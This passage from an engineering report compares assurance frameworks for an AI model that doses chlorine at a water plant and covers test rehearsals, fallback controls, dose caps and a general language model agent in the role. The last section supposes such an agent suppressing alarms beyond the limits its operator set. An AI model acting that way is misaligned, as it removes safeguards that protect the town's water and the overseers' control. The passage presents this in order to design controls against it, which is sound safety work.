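| Safety case: voluntary | Analyser error that the argument allows | Person the case names | Correction of the case after a failed check | A case for the model alone can miss the analyser |
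| Functional safety: voluntary | Cap on the dose; trip with its own analyser | Protection equipment, then the operator | A safe state | Weeks at 3.0 mg/L without a trip |
| Aviation method: out of scope, comparison only | Operating domain, including analyser error | Supervising operator | Degraded mode; review of monitoring data | A slow drift can look like normal input |
| EU AI Act: binding in the EU from December 2027, if the model is a safety component | Provider's own tests and limits | Trained person the company appoints | Stop in a safe state; company tells the provider | No figure for analyser error |
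| CISA guidance: voluntary | Plant's own thresholds | Plant staff | Return to non-AI control | The non-AI controller may use the same analyser |

### One rehearsal, several requirements

Before the model goes live, engineers could feed the installed system a false reading that falls a little every hour, while sending the treated water to waste. They would record when an alarm sounded, how high the true residual rose, who responded and what dose the fallback used. A second run could copy Glassford by dropping the reading suddenly to zero.

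In a safety case, the record would help answer the objection that the analyser may drift. Functional safety engineers could use it to check that the separate trip works when the main analyser is wrong. Aviation's method also calls for testing the installed version with abnormal inputs. A provider that had set the pass mark beforehand could count the record towards the AI Act's testing. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), written by officials from ten US states and Ontario, recommends similar challenge tests before a plant that treats river or lake water runs unattended. The tests are part of a demonstration that lasts at least six months, with a certified operator on duty.

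The rehearsal would not show how often the trip fails, where the training data came from or whether the company has appointed an overseer. Six months of weekly samples would not establish the analyser's reliability either. Even if all 26 agreed with the analyser, the failure rate for such checks could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

### Where the requirements conflict

**Shutdown and water supply.** The Great Lakes board requires unattended plants to shut down automatically on every major alarm and forbids an automatic restart. Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* likewise accepts automatic shutdown only with a manual restart, except at some groundwater plants. Requiring a manual restart prevents a faulty system from switching itself back on, but a town cannot go long without water. If the town uses 6 million litres a day and the plant has 2 million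 litres to spare, staff have eight hours before the water runs out. They have less time if water must also stay in the same tank long enough for the chlorine to work.

For this fault, a shutdown would do more harm than the extra chlorine. The plant should stop automatically if the dosing pump fails or a trustworthy reading shows too little chlorine. If two analysers merely disagree, the controller can keep the dose per litre fixed while someone takes a sample. Under federal rules, a plant whose continuous analyser has failed may already take hand samples every four hours instead, but it must repair the analyser within five working days.

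A standby controller that tracks the current setting, as the boiler's does, would take over at the inflated dose. The fallback should instead start from the last dose that a hand sample confirmed, adjusted if the river has changed since, and staff should accept a jump in the dose at the handover.

A fixed cap on the chlorine dose can prevent adequate disinfection. After a storm, the water might use up 3.9 mg/L of chlorine, so a dose at the cap would leave only 0.1 mg/L, half the legal minimum. A qualified operator with a fresh sample should therefore be able to raise the cap for a limited time. The model should not be able to raise it, because the cap is meant to protect against the model.

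The operator at Acharacle recalibrated the analyser, assuming this would fix the problem, but the chlorine stayed high. Wendelken and colleagues tell staff to rule out a fault in the analyser before adjusting it, and to take another sample a day later. Before making any adjustment, staff should also save the old reading, the sample result and the model's log, since an investigation may need all three.

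### If a language model agent sets the dose

Now suppose a general-purpose language model agent replaces the narrow model. It reads the sensor data, the maintenance log and the staff's messages, and sends the controller a dose setting every five minutes.

The provisions that never depended on the model work as before, including the dose cap, pump size, separate analyser, hand samples, manual restart and stored water. If the agent proposed 40 mg/L, the controller would still allow only 4.0 mg/L.

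Most of the evidence about the model itself no longer applies, because neither AMLAS nor learning assurance suits a general model, and the developer's own safety tests do not cover chlorine dosing. In the EU, the water company may also become the provider. The guidance from CISA and that from the Australian Cyber Security Centre both weigh against giving an agent this job. Neither is binding, but a company that ignored both would have trouble defending its decision after an accident.

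The agent also brings a new hazard because it can do more than choose a dose. If it had permission to manage alarms, it might read that the analyser is awaiting repair and suppress the alarms, as people did at Glassford. If this broke limits its operator had set, it could count as a control incident under the October 2026 US guidance. The controller should therefore accept nothing from the agent except a dose.

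The agent would be more useful as an adviser. It could notice that the dose has risen for two weeks while the river has not changed, find in the log that nobody has cleaned the sensor, and ask for a hand sample days before the next one is due. It could do this without controlling the plant. CISA recommends designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to the control network. The narrow model, or a simple rule based on flow, could keep setting the dose.
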